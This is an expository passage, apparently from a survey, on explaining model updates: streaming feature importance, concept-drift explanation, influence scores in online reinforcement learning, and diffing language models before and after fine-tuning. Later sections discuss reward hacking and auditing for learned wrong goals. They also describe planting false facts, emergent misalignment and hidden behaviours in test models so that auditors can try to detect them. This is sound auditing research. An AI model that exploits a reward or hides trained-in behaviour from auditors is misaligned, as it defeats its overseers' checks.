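$$\phi_j = \mathbb{E}\,\lVert h(x_{-j}, \tilde{x}_j) - y \rVert - \mathbb{E}\,\lVert h(x) - y \rVert$$

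where $y$ is the correct answer, $x_{-j}$ stands for the other inputs, and $\tilde{x}_j$ is a value of input $j$ borrowed from another record.

Fumagalli, Muschalik and colleagues (2022) work out an example in *Incremental Permutation Feature Importance (iPFI)* with invented loan applicants, whose ages are spread evenly from 20 to 80 and salaries from 20,000 to 150,000. The rule puts people under 40 in class A if they earn between 50,000 and 100,000. From 40 to 59 the band is 75,000 to 125,000, and from 60 it is 25,000 to 75,000. Each band covers 5/13 of the salary range. If a model has learned the rule perfectly, replacing an applicant's salary with another applicant's causes a mistake when exactly one of the two salaries lies inside the band. The importance of salary is the probability of such a mistake, 2 × 5/13 × 8/13 = 0.47. The same kind of calculation gives 0.34 for age.

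### Keeping the score current

Shuffling a column requires all the records at once, but a stream learner has usually discarded most of them. iPFI instead makes a single substitution. When a record arrives, the program predicts its answer, then replaces one input with the value from an earlier record and predicts again. The difference between the two errors is the latest measurement, $\lambda_t$. The model learns from the record only after this measurement.

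Suppose a 30-year-old earning 60,000 applies, and the program borrows a salary of 120,000. The prediction changes from A to B, which is wrong, so the measurement is 1. With a borrowed salary of 90,000 the prediction stays at A and the measurement is 0. A single result like this is nearly worthless, so iPFI blends it into a running estimate:

$$\hat{\phi}_t = (1-a)\,\hat{\phi}_{t-1} + a\,\lambda_t$$

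The number $a$ sets how quickly old measurements lose weight in the estimate. When $a$ is 0.01, each new record reduces the weight of an old measurement by 1%, so the weight halves in about 69 records ($0.99^{69} \approx 0.5$). Fumagalli and colleagues found values between 0.001 and 0.01 reasonable. The table shows how the choice of $a$ affects the estimate of salary's importance, if the measurements are independent and the program makes one substitution per record.

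| $a$ | Records until a measurement's weight halves | Records until 90% of a sudden change shows | Typical random error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 69 | about 230 | 0.035 |
| 0.001 | 693 | about 2,300 | 0.011 |

The experiments show the same trade-off. In one, the classification rule changed after 15,000 of 20,000 records. Fumagalli and colleagues measured the error by comparing the running scores with a full recalculation at intervals, scaling both to run from 0 to 1, and adding up the differences over all inputs. The median error was 0.061 with the slow setting and 0.128 with the fast one before the change, and 0.246 and 0.077 after it. An engineer who doesn't know when the next change will come can't choose the best setting in advance, though she could run both.

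The source of the borrowed values also matters. They can be drawn with equal probability from all past records, or from a small store in which each new record overwrites a random entry, so that recent records are more likely to be in it. On a stream of electricity prices, the two options were about equally accurate until the researchers swapped the values of the most important input with those of another after 20,000 records. After the swap, the median error was 0.353 when drawing from all past records and 0.037 when drawing from the store. Old values had produced combinations that no longer occurred, and the model's mistakes on those were misleading.

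Even a well-tuned score lags behind the model. If the model changes with every record, the score reflects a mix of the model's recent versions. Fumagalli and colleagues prove only that the resulting bias is limited by how much those versions differ.

### Dividing the credit among inputs

Permutation scores rank the inputs, but their sum has no particular meaning. SAGE, which uses a rule from game theory for sharing gains, produces scores that add up to the total drop in error from using all the inputs. It starts from the error of a model that has no inputs and always gives its average prediction. It then reveals the inputs one by one and credits each with the drop in error that follows. Because the credit depends on the order, SAGE averages it over all orders.

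A forecaster with two inputs, price and demand, might have an error of 0.60 with neither input, 0.40 with price alone, 0.50 with demand alone and 0.25 with both. Adding price first reduces the error by 0.20, and then adding demand reduces it by another 0.15. If demand is added first, it reduces the error by 0.10, and price then reduces it by 0.25. The average reduction across the two orders is 0.225 for price and 0.125 for demand, which add up to the full reduction of 0.35, from 0.60 to 0.25.

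*iSAGE* (Muschalik, Fumagalli and colleagues, 2023) adapts this to streams. For each record, the program draws one random order of the inputs, reveals them in that order, and fills in the hidden ones with values from stored records. It then smooths the credits with the same rule as iPFI. With eight inputs and five fillings per step, this takes about 40 extra predictions per record.

### A change that accuracy did not show

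Both methods have been tested on the same real data, a stream of 45,312 records from the electricity market of New South Wales. The task is to predict from eight inputs whether the price will go up or down. One input, the price in the neighbouring state of Victoria, is zero in roughly the first 20,000 records. Scrambling a column of zeros changes nothing, so this input's importance must be zero throughout those records.

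The model was an adaptive random forest, a collection of decision trees that keeps learning and checks for drift. The forest adapted when the Victorian prices began to arrive, but its accuracy did not visibly change, so an engineer monitoring only accuracy would have missed the adaptation. The importance curves from iPFI and iSAGE both showed the change and ranked the inputs similarly.

This is good evidence that importance can reveal an update that accuracy does not show, and the forest was learning at the time. But the correct answer is only partly known. The Victorian price was useless while it was constant, but nobody knows how much the forest should have relied on it later. Neither team tested whether people can read such curves correctly, and both call for such a test.

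### Accuracy and cost against recalculation

Most of the comparisons against a more reliable reference use models that had stopped learning. Fumagalli and colleagues trained five models offline, ran iPFI over the data as if it were a stream, and compared the result with ordinary permutation importance. The summed error was about 0.01 on the loan data, about 0.04 on the electricity data, and around 0.13 on a set of marketing calls.

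Muschalik and colleagues built a harder test. They trained six forests in advance on different loan rules, calculated each one's SAGE scores, and then made a stream that switched between the forests at random. The right answer was therefore known at every moment, although each forest was frozen. The rival method recalculated SAGE from scratch on the latest 1,000 records. It did so every 50 records, which costs 20 times as much as iSAGE. (Doing it after every record would cost 1,000 times as much.)

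When the forests were switched every 2,000 records on average, the mean squared error was 0.038 for iSAGE and 0.420 for the more compute-intensive method. After a switch, the other method evaluated the new forest on records that followed the old rule, which the new forest got wrong. In some runs it settled on the new values sooner than iSAGE, so its disadvantage lay mostly in the period of change. An explanation of an update has to cover that period, but a sudden swap of frozen forests is simpler than a single model gradually revising itself. Muschalik and colleagues note that nobody has defined the correct running explanation for real streams with hidden drift.

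Using the importance scores that a decision tree produces as it is built takes less computation. *Dynamic Features Adaptation in Networking* (2025) warns against relying on these scores during drift, reporting that they often disagree with SHAP, a more computationally demanding method related to SAGE, especially when the data have drifted and the tree has not yet adapted. Its proposed algorithm tests each new batch for drift, runs SHAP when it finds some, and otherwise uses the tree's own scores. This is a sensible way to save computation, but it makes the scores harder to interpret. If they jump when drift is detected, the model may have changed, or the algorithm may only have switched to SHAP.

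### Explaining the world instead of the model

Other work explains the drift itself and can do so without examining the deployed model. In *Counterfactual Explanations of Concept Drift*, Hinder and Hammer (2020) show people pairs of contrasting records. They train a classifier to predict from a record's contents whether it comes from before or after the change, and they score each record by how identifiable its period is. A record that is equally likely to be old or new scores 0, one with a 90% chance of being new scores 0.53, and one that could only be new scores 1. The method picks typical records with high scores and matches each with a similar record from the other period.

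One experiment used handwritten digits, with 1s and 3s before the change, 7s and 8s after it, and 4s throughout. The method left out the 4s and tended to pair 1s with 7s and 3s with 8s, so a person looking at the pairs could see which digits had replaced which.

*Model based Explanations of Concept Drift* (Hinder, Vaquet and colleagues, 2023) generalises the idea. Once a model can tell old data from new, any method for explaining models will also explain the drift. For example, if scrambling an input makes the model worse at telling old records from new, that input has drifted, either by itself or in its relation to the other inputs.

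Their tests of this gave mixed results. They altered between one and five inputs partway through short streams and checked whether the altered ones ranked highest, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. With a decision tree and noise added to one input, ordinary permutation importance scored 0.92 and iPFI only 0.54. With a small neural network and noise on five inputs, iPFI did better, at 0.84 against 0.68. Hinder and colleagues conclude that the batch methods do not outperform the incremental one. That may be fair overall, but it does not hold for the decision tree with one noisy input.

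On simulated pressure readings from a water network, the same approach identified the faulty sensors after some delay. Muschalik and colleagues had similar success with iSAGE on 29 simulated sensors. Their model was a neural network trained to reproduce its inputs and updated after every reading. Dividing its error among the sensors made each faulty one easy to spot. Few experiments in this literature have both a model that is learning and a known right answer, as this one did.

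### When the two accounts disagree

The electricity data show why the two kinds of explanation need separate names. Hinder and Hammer date the drift to record 17,423, on 2 May 1997, when a national market opened and the data gained three new inputs from interstate trade. In their contrasting pairs, only Victorian demand and power transfer between the states differ noticeably. The Victorian price shows almost no drift, yet Muschalik and colleagues trace the change in the forest to that input.

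Both accounts could be right, because an input can matter a lot to a model without having changed much. A price that moves by small amounts, on the scale the method uses, adds little to the distance between two records, but a decision tree can still split on it. This explanation is a guess, and the two teams also place the start of the new values at somewhat different points.

An importance curve alone can't show whether the model or the data changed, because the score depends on both. Suppose the loan model never changes again, but people over 40 stop applying. Scrambling ages among people under 40 never moves anyone into a different age group, so the importance of age falls from 0.34 to zero. On a chart, this would look the same as a drop caused by a model update. To tell the difference, the engineer has to keep an old copy of the model and measure importance for both the old and current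 models on the same records.

Importance scores can also stay the same when the model has changed. Suppose drift reverses the loan rule, so that applicants who belonged in class A now belong in B and vice versa, and the model adapts perfectly. It now gives every applicant the opposite answer, but the importance of salary is still 0.47 and that of age is still 0.34, because the scores measure how much an input matters, not the direction of its effect.

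Stable scores are therefore weak evidence of a stable model. *From drift to adaptation to the failed ml model* (2026) describes an industrial model that predicts a flue-gas measurement and is updated with batches of five or eight days of data. Three ways of updating it left the importance ranking of its inputs nearly the same, despite drift. The paper treats this consistency as a sign that the importance analysis is accurate and the models are stable. It might be, but the ranking would also have stayed the same if the model had learned to use its main input differently.

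### Explanations that expire

The scores so far have described the model as a whole. Explaining a single decision, such as why a person was refused a loan, requires a local attribution, which divides one prediction among its inputs. Haug, Braun and colleagues (2022), in *Change Detection for Local Explainability in Evolving Data Streams*, show that one update can make such an explanation obsolete. This can happen even if the right answers haven't changed, because a shift in who applies may also move the boundary the model has learned.

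Recalculating every past explanation after every update would usually cost too much. Haug and colleagues use a property that most attribution methods share, namely that the shares add up to the difference between the prediction and a baseline:

$$f_t(x) - \phi^0_t = \sum_j \phi^j_t(x)$$

Here $f_t(x)$ is the prediction for this person at time $t$, the baseline $\phi^0_t$ is a neutral prediction, and $\phi^j_t(x)$ is the share of input $j$. If the left side changes, at least one share must have changed, so the program can detect that change without calculating any shares. Checking every past applicant would still take many predictions, so the full method monitors groups of similar recent cases. Haug and colleagues report that it detects local changes reliably and avoids many recalculations.

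The check can show that an explanation is out of date, but not that it is still correct. Suppose the prediction is 0.7 and the baseline 0.5, with income contributing +0.3 and debts −0.1. After an update, the prediction could still be 0.7, with income at −0.1 and debts at +0.3. The check misses this change because the total is the same, but the applicant's explanation is now wrong.

### Right answers for the wrong reason

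The loan data also contain a small test of whether a model adapted for the right reason. Applicants earning more than 75,000 receive no commission, and the others receive a random amount between 10,000 and 75,000. The rule for class A does not use commission, but commission carries information about salary, and the forest came to rely on commission in both the iPFI and iSAGE experiments.

Whether the explanation shows this depends on how the program fills in hidden inputs. Muschalik and colleagues tried two ways. If the program draws a commission that fits the applicant's salary, the records stay realistic, but commission gets almost no credit because it adds no information beyond salary. Drawing commissions regardless of salary reveals the forest's reliance on them, but it also creates impossible applicants, such as one with a salary of 120,000 and a commission of 50,000. A critic could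 say that the model's behaviour on people who can't exist is irrelevant.

The second way seems better for checking an update, because the link between salary and commission is a company policy, which can change. If it does, applicants with previously impossible combinations of salary and commission will start to apply, and a forest that has learned to use commission will make mistakes about them. A reader can use the scores to spot this risk in advance, but only if they already know that commission shouldn't matter. Otherwise, commission would look like one more useful input.

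An owner could know every input a system uses and still not know what goal its actions serve. For example, two versions of the shop's server program could have identical importance scores because both rely heavily on the number of visitors. When visitors arrive, one version might add servers to keep the pages fast, while the other removes servers to save electricity. iPFI and iSAGE would also need some changes before they could score either program, because both methods compare predictions with a correct answer for each record, and a program that chooses actions receives only a reward.

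## Experiments in reinforcement learning: finding the experiences that shaped an update

Even when a program learns only from rewards for its actions, an engineer can ask which of its recent experiences produced an update. Hu, Wu and colleagues (2025) describe *A Snapshot of Influence* as the first study of this question for online reinforcement learning. "Online" here means that the policy learns from data its own latest version has just collected, whether in a simulator or in use. The experiments in this section all took place in simulators or on stored prompts, but the systems were learning during them, and their behaviour affected their later data.

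### One round of training

Hu and colleagues study proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a widely used training method that alternates between collecting data and learning from it. In most of their tasks, the current policy takes 2,048 actions per round, and PPO stores a record of each in a buffer. Each record contains the situation, the action, the reward and the probability the policy gave to that action. It also contains estimates of the total reward to expect from the situation and of the action's advantage.

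Training then makes ten passes over the buffer in small batches. Each step raises the probability of actions with positive advantage estimates and lowers the probability of the others. A cap removes the incentive to change any action's probability by more than 20% in one round. The updated policy then fills a new buffer.

The data are fixed within a round, so the problem of a different learner collecting different data arises only in the next round. Hu and colleagues therefore explain only the change from one checkpoint to the next, using only that round's records, and call this local attribution.

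The engineer first chooses a target function, which is the quantity whose change she wants to explain. One option is the logarithm of the probability of a particular action in a particular situation, $\log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)$, where $\theta$ stands for the policy's weights. The other is a stand-in for expected return, the total reward the policy can expect:

$$f^{\text{return}}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[\hat{A}(s,a)\,\log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)\right]$$

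The function averages over the round's own buffer and keeps the advantage estimates $\hat{A}$ fixed. It rises when the policy makes better-than-average actions more likely. Hu and colleagues use it because returns from actual trials are very noisy and each new policy would meet different situations.

### Why a positive product means a push towards the target

The influence score of record $z_i$ is a sum over the training steps $j$ that used it:

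$$I_i = \sum_j \nabla f(\theta_j) \cdot \nabla L(\theta_j, z_i)$$

Here $L$ is the objective that PPO maximizes. A gradient, written $\nabla$, lists how fast a quantity rises as each weight increases. The record's gradient is therefore the direction in which training on that record moves the weights, and the target's gradient is the direction that raises the target fastest. The dot product multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds the results. If the sum is positive, the directions broadly agree and a small step on the record raises the target, while a negative sum means the step lowers it.

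Suppose the shop's policy has one weight for a busy site and one for night-time. Both are zero, so it adds a server half the time in every situation. The engineer's target is adding a server on a busy morning, and its gradient is (0.5, 0). One record comes from a busy night, when the program added a server and the advantage estimate was 2. The record's gradient is (1, 1), so the dot product of the two gradients is 0.5 × 1 + 0 × 1 = 0.5. If a training step raises both weights by 0.1, the probability of adding a server on a busy morning rises from 0.5 to 0.525. The logarithm of that probability rises by 0.049, close to the predicted 0.1 × 0.5.

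A record of doing nothing on a busy morning, with an advantage of −2, also scores 0.5, because making one of two actions less likely makes the other more likely. A record from a quiet night scores zero, because it changes only the night-time weight. So the score depends on the advantage estimate and on how similarly the policy represents the two situations.

### Harmful records had wrong advantage estimates

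To see what held learning back, Hu and colleagues looked at the records with the most negative scores for the return target. In FrozenLake, an agent crosses a four-by-four grid to a goal without falling into holes. In the most harmful records, moves away from the goal had positive advantage estimates and moves towards it had negative ones. This pattern appeared in rounds 2, 5 and 10.

They checked this against better estimates of the advantages, made by averaging over many trials. For many of the harmful records, the original estimate had the wrong sign, and the errors were large. The plot shows the product of the estimated and true advantage falling from the most helpful record to the most harmful, so influence and the product rise together. In the main text, they mistakenly call this correlation negative.

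The scoring method partly explains this finding. At the start of a round, apart from details of scaling, the gradient of the return target is the average of the records' own gradients. A record therefore gets a negative score when its gradient points against those of the rest of its buffer. If most of the advantage estimates are roughly right, the records that disagree with the rest will mostly be the ones with wrong estimates. Hu and colleagues argue that this makes the combined signal fairly robust, but acknowledge that it becomes unreliable when training is going badly. In round 9 of their driving task, ordinary training made the policy worse, and removing the "harmful" records didn't help.

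Wrong estimates may not be the whole explanation either. In FrozenLake, removing records whose advantage estimates had the wrong sign worked almost as well as using influence scores, but in MiniGrid, a larger navigation task, it made training worse than removing nothing. The "true" advantages were probably too noisy in MiniGrid, since the agent seldom met the same situation twice, but influence may also depend on something other than errors in the advantage estimates.

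### Learning to slow down behind another car

The driving task, Highway, rewards speed and penalises collisions. Hu and colleagues chose one behaviour the policy learned, slowing down when tailing another vehicle. They tracked the records with the highest scores for this behaviour over 100 rounds and found three phases.

In the first phase, the top-ranked records were those where slowing down had a positive advantage or another action had a negative one, regardless of traffic. In the second, the top-ranked records came from situations that resembled tailing. In the third, learning had nearly converged, most scores were close to zero, and the ranking was mostly noise.

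They measured the shift with roughness, the average squared difference between the scores of two records, with similar pairs counting for more. Roughness was high in the first phase, fell sharply in the second, and stayed low with small fluctuations in the third. Acrobot, a task of swinging a two-part arm up to a target height, showed the same sequence. These results cover only one behaviour in each of two simulators. Similarity was also measured using the fully trained network, so it may not match what the policy treated as similar early in training.

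The phases still matter to anyone showing these records to a user. Early in training, the records that led the car to slow down behind others may show no other car nearby. A user would probably reject them as an explanation and prefer a more plausible but less faithful one. Late in training, the method still lists top records, but the list means very little.

### Filtering the buffer

If the scores identify harmful records, training without them should produce a better policy. Hu and colleagues tested this prediction one round at a time by removing every record with a negative return score and retraining from the same checkpoint. This mostly improved the policy, whereas removing a similar number of records at random mostly made it worse.

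They then built the filter into training, in a method called iterative influence-based filtering. After each round of data collection, the program scores the buffer, drops some of the negative records, trains on the rest and collects new data. Across six tasks, the method needed 20% to 67% fewer rounds to match ordinary training. Scoring added at most a quarter of a second per round, so a developer could run it at every update.

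The best share of negative records to drop ranged from half in simple tasks to about 6% in a walking task, and Hu and colleagues report results with the best share for each task. Dropping all the negative records was often worse. When two records each look harmful, removing either one may do no damage but removing both may make training worse, so the effect of removing a group isn't the sum of its records' scores. Better training is therefore good evidence that the scores contain information about groups of records, but weak evidence that any single record's score is right.

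The language-model test used GPT-Neo, a model with 2.7 billion weights, to continue short prompts, and a classifier rewarded it for text that was not toxic. Each record was a whole prompt and its continuation, and the filter dropped about half of the records in each round. Filtered training matched ordinary training in about a third of the rounds and a sixth of the time. This gain came from a target function that used only the advantage estimate at the end of each text. With the return target from the simpler tasks, filtering ended up no better than ordinary training.

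### Following a record through later rounds

A record's effect doesn't stop at the end of its round. Liu, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *RL-IF*, ask how the policy would differ several rounds later if training had skipped one use of one record. They estimate how far this would displace the weights, and carry the displacement forward through every later round. If $d_0$ is the displacement at the start of a round and $d_j$ the displacement after its $j$-th training step, then

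$$d_j = A_j\, d_{j-1} + B_j\, d_0$$

The matrix $A$ describes how a training step shrinks or enlarges an existing displacement. With a single weight and $A = 0.8$, a displacement of 0.10 falls to 0.033 after five steps. The matrix $B$ adds the effect of different data. A policy displaced by $d_0$ at the start of the round would have chosen different actions and so trained on different records. The score is the product of the final displacement and the target's gradient. One backward pass through the saved training history computes the scores for all the records.

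Liu and colleagues found that counting effects on later rounds can change whether a record is judged helpful or harmful. In LunarLander, where the agent lands a spacecraft, some records of actions that steadied the craft looked harmful within their own round but helped the policy in later rounds. Scores based on a single round also tended to overestimate the long-term value of records from late in an episode.

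The full version uses both matrices and approximates intervention, in which the altered learner collects its own later data. The version that needs less computation drops $B$, so it estimates replay on the recorded data. Hu and colleagues concede that their score has no clear counterfactual interpretation. It adds up a record's contributions to the updates in its round, but ignores how skipping one contribution would have changed the next. Rege treats this score as an approximation to the effect over a short window.

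| Score | What the comparison skips | Later training steps | Later data | When it measures the target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Local score | One record's pushes in one round | As they happened | Not considered | Within the round |
| RL-IF without $B$ | One use of one record | Respond to the change | As recorded | Several rounds later |
| Full RL-IF | One use of one record | Respond to the change | Respond to the change | Several rounds later |

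Even the full version doesn't account for the different situations that an altered policy's actions would lead to. In practice, Liu and colleagues calculate $B$ from the probabilities of actions in the situations the learner met, so the calculation covers only the different actions the altered policy would take in those situations. This omission could be large for a system like Lyft's, whose matches change where the drivers are.

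### Checking the scores by retraining

The direct check is to remove records, retrain, and see whether the policy changes as predicted. A single record usually makes too little difference to measure, so Liu and colleagues removed 100 random groups of 4,096 records in each of two simulated walking tasks. They retrained 32 times without each group, letting the altered policies collect new data, and compared the actual changes with the sums of the scores. The rank correlation, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance, was 0.19 on the Ant task and 0.22 on HalfCheetah for both versions of RL-IF, compared with 0.06 and 0.14 for the local score. RL-IF is clearly better, but a correlation of about 0.2 is too weak to rely on for explaining one particular change.

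The FrozenLake experiment could test single records, using 256 retraining runs. The full version reached a correlation of 0.69, compared with 0.54 for the local score and 0.46 for the version without $B$. The last two figures are too uncertain to rank against each other. Replay did noticeably worse than the full version here, although it had matched it in the walking tasks. The learning rate was 50 times higher in FrozenLake, which fits Rege's result that replay and intervention converge as the steps get smaller.

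Liu and colleagues also prove a limit on how much the different data can matter. Relative to the effect of the training steps, the gap after $H$ rounds is at most $e^{\alpha}H^{\alpha} - 1$, where $\alpha$ depends on the learning rate and on how sensitive the system is. With $\alpha = 0.1$, the limit is 30% after 5 rounds and 75% after 100. But the proof assumes that the learning rate keeps shrinking over the rounds. A system that has to keep up with drift can't let its learning rate shrink towards zero, so the guarantee doesn't cover many of the systems where it would be most useful.

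For filtering, Liu and colleagues used the version without $B$. Their program trains normally for up to five rounds, scores all the records, returns to the starting checkpoint and retrains without the worst records. On six tasks, it needed about 43% less data on average than ordinary training to reach the same performance. It had the highest peak return on every task, although its lead over local filtering on LunarLander was negligible. The extra work increased the computation in each round by between 62% and 128%, and on two tasks the program took longer overall than ordinary training. In a toxicity test with the same language model, it was more than three times as fast as ordinary training and more than twice as fast as local filtering.

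### When a helpful record teaches the wrong goal

In all these filtering experiments, a record counts as helpful if it raises the reward as written. If the reward is badly written, a record can get a high score for teaching the policy something the designers would reject.

In the shop example with the reward that counts every request, including the copying program's, the server program adds a server during one of the copier's daytime visits. The advantage estimate is 2, and with the same two weights as before, the record's gradient is (1, 0). If the return target contains only this case, its gradient is also (1, 0), so the record scores +1 and counts as helpful. But the owner pays for the server and gains nothing, so suppose the advantage is −1 by her standards. A target based on her judgement then has the gradient (−0.5, 0), and the same record scores −0.5, even though the update is the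 same.

Filtering by the written reward could make the program learn the wrong goal faster. Some records of the copier's visits will have advantage estimates that are wrong when judged by the written reward but happen to discourage the extra server. The filter would tend to remove those records.

An auditor therefore has to choose a different target function. If she already suspects a particular behaviour, she can use the action target, which doesn't involve the reward at all. She would ask which records raised the probability of adding a server when only the copier is visiting. Hu and colleagues' driving experiment did the same thing for a behaviour that was desirable. For a broader check, she can assemble $n$ test cases and replace the advantage estimates with her own judgements:

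$$f^{\text{audit}}(\theta) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} G(s_i, a_i)\,\log \pi_\theta(a_i \mid s_i)$$

Here $G(s_i, a_i)$ is positive if action $a_i$ serves the intended goal in situation $s_i$, and negative if it works against it. These judgements have to come from outside the program, as in any check against the intended goal. The cases must also include some in which the reward and the goal disagree, because otherwise the same records may score well on both the audit and the reward. Such cases are hard to find, since a designer who had thought of them would probably have written a better reward.

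The closest experiment to this is in *Learning from the Right Rollouts* (Shu, Zhang and Hullman, 2026). They trained language models with PPO on mathematics, physics and everyday reasoning. They scored each attempt against worked solutions of a kind that people prefer, rather than against the training reward. An attempt scored well if learning from it would also make the model more likely to produce those solutions. They discarded attempts with negative scores and gave more weight to the highest-scoring ones. Like Hu and colleagues' filter, their method covered only the current update.

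Shu and colleagues compared this with ordinary PPO for five models on three sets of problems. Exact-match accuracy was higher in all 15 comparisons, by 3 to 13 percentage points. They also report less unfaithful reasoning, in which a model reaches the right answer through steps that don't support it. A reward for correct answers doesn't penalize that fault, so the target function here covers something the reward leaves out.

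But this is only a partial test of goal checking. The worked solutions end in correct answers, so the target and the reward mostly agree. The harder case is when they conflict. The target also favours attempts that resemble the examples, so it could penalise a sound solution that takes an unusual approach.

In the toxicity tests, Hu and colleagues and Liu and colleagues both graded the finished model with a different classifier from the one that supplied the reward. Liu and colleagues said they did this to guard against reward hacking, where a system earns reward in a way that defeats the reward's purpose. They also checked that the filtered model's text was as fluent and varied as the ordinary model's at the same level of toxicity. These checks on the result are useful, but the scores used to decide which records to keep still came from the training reward.

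Neither team gave a system a deliberately faulty reward. Doing so would make a much stronger test, because the experimenters would know which episodes had led the policy to exploit the fault. They could then check whether those episodes are rated harmful under an auditor's target but helpful under the return target.

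## Experiments with planted changes: comparing a language model before and after training

A language model writes text by predicting one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Researchers already test methods for explaining these models against a known right answer. They plant a behaviour or false fact in a model, then check whether a method, or an auditor using it, can identify the change.

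Model diffing compares two versions of a model to find what training changed. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Understanding AI from the Inside* that developers specify how a model learns but not what it learns. Developers therefore need model diffing. In the experiments with planted changes, the models were trained offline, and both versions stayed fixed during the comparison. The methods mostly describe a change without identifying the experience that caused it.

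### What researchers plant and how they grade the answer

Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on a smaller set of data, and narrow fine-tuning uses data about a single subject or behaviour. Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) collected 33 narrowly fine-tuned models for *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, based on seven original models ranging from 1 to 32 billion weights.

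Twenty of the 33 models had learned false facts from invented documents, such as that cakes should be baked at 450 degrees. Six had trained on bad advice about medicine, finance or extreme sports. Such training can make a model give harmful answers on other subjects too, an effect called emergent misalignment. Another six played a guessing game in which they hinted at a secret word without saying it, and one had learned a preference for cats from lists of numbers. Some changes were planted in more than one model, so there are only 12 distinct changes.

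The auditor, a language model called GPT-5, could send prompts to both versions and then had to describe what the training had taught. A second language model, which had been given the answer, graded the description from 1 to 5. When the training had taught a false fact, a description that named only the general topic got a 2, and higher grades required specific claims.

A planted change is a poor test if the model reveals it when asked. *AuditBench* (2026), a set of test models for auditors, therefore requires that its models not reveal the change when asked directly. The guessing-game models would not meet this requirement. They openly said they were playing a game, so auditors who could only chat with them did well.

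### Subtracting one version's activations from the other's

Activations are the numbers a model computes internally as it processes text. Minder and colleagues gave both versions the same 10,000 random web texts, which had nothing to do with the planted change. At each of the first five tokens, they subtracted the original model's activations from the fine-tuned model's and averaged the results:

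$$\bar\delta_j = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\left(h^{\text{ft}}_{n,j} - h^{\text{base}}_{n,j}\right)$$

Here $h_{n,j}$ is the list of activations in the model's middle layer at token $j$ of text $n$, and $N$ is the number of texts. The labels "ft" and "base" mark the fine-tuned and original versions of the model.

Suppose a model has two activations. On one text, fine-tuning changes them from (2.0, 1.0) to (2.2, 1.5), and on another from (−1.0, 3.0) to (−1.2, 3.5). The differences are (0.2, 0.5) and (−0.2, 0.5), which average to (0, 0.5). Averaging cancels the shifts that depend on the text and leaves the shift that training added on every text.

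The average difference is a list of numbers. Minder and colleagues turned it into words with three tools, which they together call the Activation Difference Lens. The logit lens puts the difference through the model's final step, which converts activations into a score for each possible next token. Patchscope inserts the difference into the model while it reads a prompt made of repeated words, and records which token the model predicts next. Steering adds the difference to the activations while the model writes.

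For the cat model, Patchscope produced "cat", "tiger" and "kitty". When the researchers steered that model and asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, it wrote about cat coffee. At the most informative position, 20% to 80% of the top 20 Patchscope tokens were relevant to the planted change across the models.

| What the auditor had | Prompts it could send | Models with grade 2 or higher | Models with grade 4 or higher |
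|---|---|---|---|
| Activation differences | 0 | 82% | 24% |
| Activation differences | 5 | 91% | 30% |
| Chat only | 50 | 39% | 1% |

The comparison is fair because the models, auditor and grading were the same throughout, and it strongly favours the activation differences. But the 91% is less impressive than it looks, because a grade of 2 may mean only that the auditor identified the topic. An owner who learns only that the training concerned baking knows where to look for changes, but does not yet know that the model now recommends the wrong oven temperature.

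### Why narrow training may be too easy to detect

The main objection to these experiments is that narrow training leaves unusually visible traces. If every training document is about cakes, a model can predict them better by always representing cakes, even when the text is about something else. Minder and colleagues raised and tested this objection themselves.

To check this, the researchers removed the constant shift by replacing the fine-tuned model's activations along that direction with the original model's. All three models they tested became worse at predicting the planted documents. Two became better at predicting ordinary text, as expected if the shift came from overfitting, meaning that the model had adapted too closely to its training data. The third, Gemma 3, gave no clear result on ordinary text because replacing activations in almost any direction disrupted it.

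They then mixed ordinary web text into the training, keeping 40,000 planted documents and adding up to 80,000 ordinary ones. Adding 4,000 weakened the trace substantially, and with equal amounts of each, no auditor averaged above 2. In Llama 3.2, the false beliefs also became noticeably weaker, so there was less to find. In the other two models, the beliefs weakened much less, so the method was missing changes that were still there.

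The general training that turns a raw language model into a chat assistant also left little or no trace in the activation differences, and training on a moderately specialised domain left a partial trace. Success at detecting narrow planted changes is therefore weak evidence that activation differences would reveal an ordinary product update.

Minder and colleagues advise researchers to mix in as much unrelated data as they can without losing the planted behaviour. *How to train your model organism* (2026) goes further by screening test models with the Activation Difference Lens. It measures the fraction of decoded tokens that a judge connects with the planted behaviour, and treats a high fraction as a sign that the model is too easy a test. This screening should produce more realistic test models. However, if researchers keep only the models on which the lens fails, they can't use those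 models to compare it fairly with other methods.

### A shared dictionary of features

The average difference is a single direction at each position, so it can blend several changes. A crosscoder is a small network meant to separate them. It learns a dictionary of features, which are directions in the activations that ideally correspond to recognisable ideas, such as "baking" or "refusing a request". It represents both versions' activations with the same short list of active features.

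If $z$ lists how strongly each feature is active, the crosscoder reconstructs the original model's activations $a$ and the fine-tuned model's activations $b$ as

$$\hat a = W_{\text{base}}\, z, \qquad \hat b = W_{\text{ft}}\, z$$

Each column of $W_{\text{base}}$ and $W_{\text{ft}}$ gives one feature's direction in the corresponding version. All but the largest entries of $z$ become zero. After training, the researcher compares the lengths of each feature's two columns. If a feature's column has length 1 in the original model and 3 in the fine-tuned model, the fine-tuned share of the total length is 3/(1+3) = 0.75. A share near 0.5 means the versions use the feature about equally, and a share near 1 suggests that fine-tuning introduced it or made it much stronger.

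Ordinary crosscoders often miss narrow changes because they are trained to reconstruct the activations as a whole. Suppose a change accounts for 1% of the activations' squared length. A crosscoder that leaves out the change can still reconstruct the other 99%, so its limited number of active features go to more common patterns.

Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026), in *Delta-Crosscoder*, add a penalty for failing to reconstruct the difference itself:

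$$\mathcal{L}_\Delta = \left\lVert (b-a) - (W_{\text{ft}} - W_{\text{base}})\begin{bmatrix}0\\ z_\Delta\end{bmatrix}\right\rVert^2$$

They reserve 20% of the dictionary for features that the versions share. The other 80%, whose activity is $z_\Delta$, is for features that may differ. The zero in the formula prevents the shared features from helping to explain the difference. In the example above, a dictionary that ignored the change would now fail on 100% of this penalty. The full training objective adds the penalty to the usual one:

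$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{recon}} + \lambda_s\,\text{sparsity}(z) + \lambda_\Delta\,\mathcal{L}_\Delta$$

where $\mathcal{L}_{\text{recon}}$ is the error in reconstructing the activations, the sparsity term keeps the list of active features short, and each $\lambda$ sets the weight of its term.

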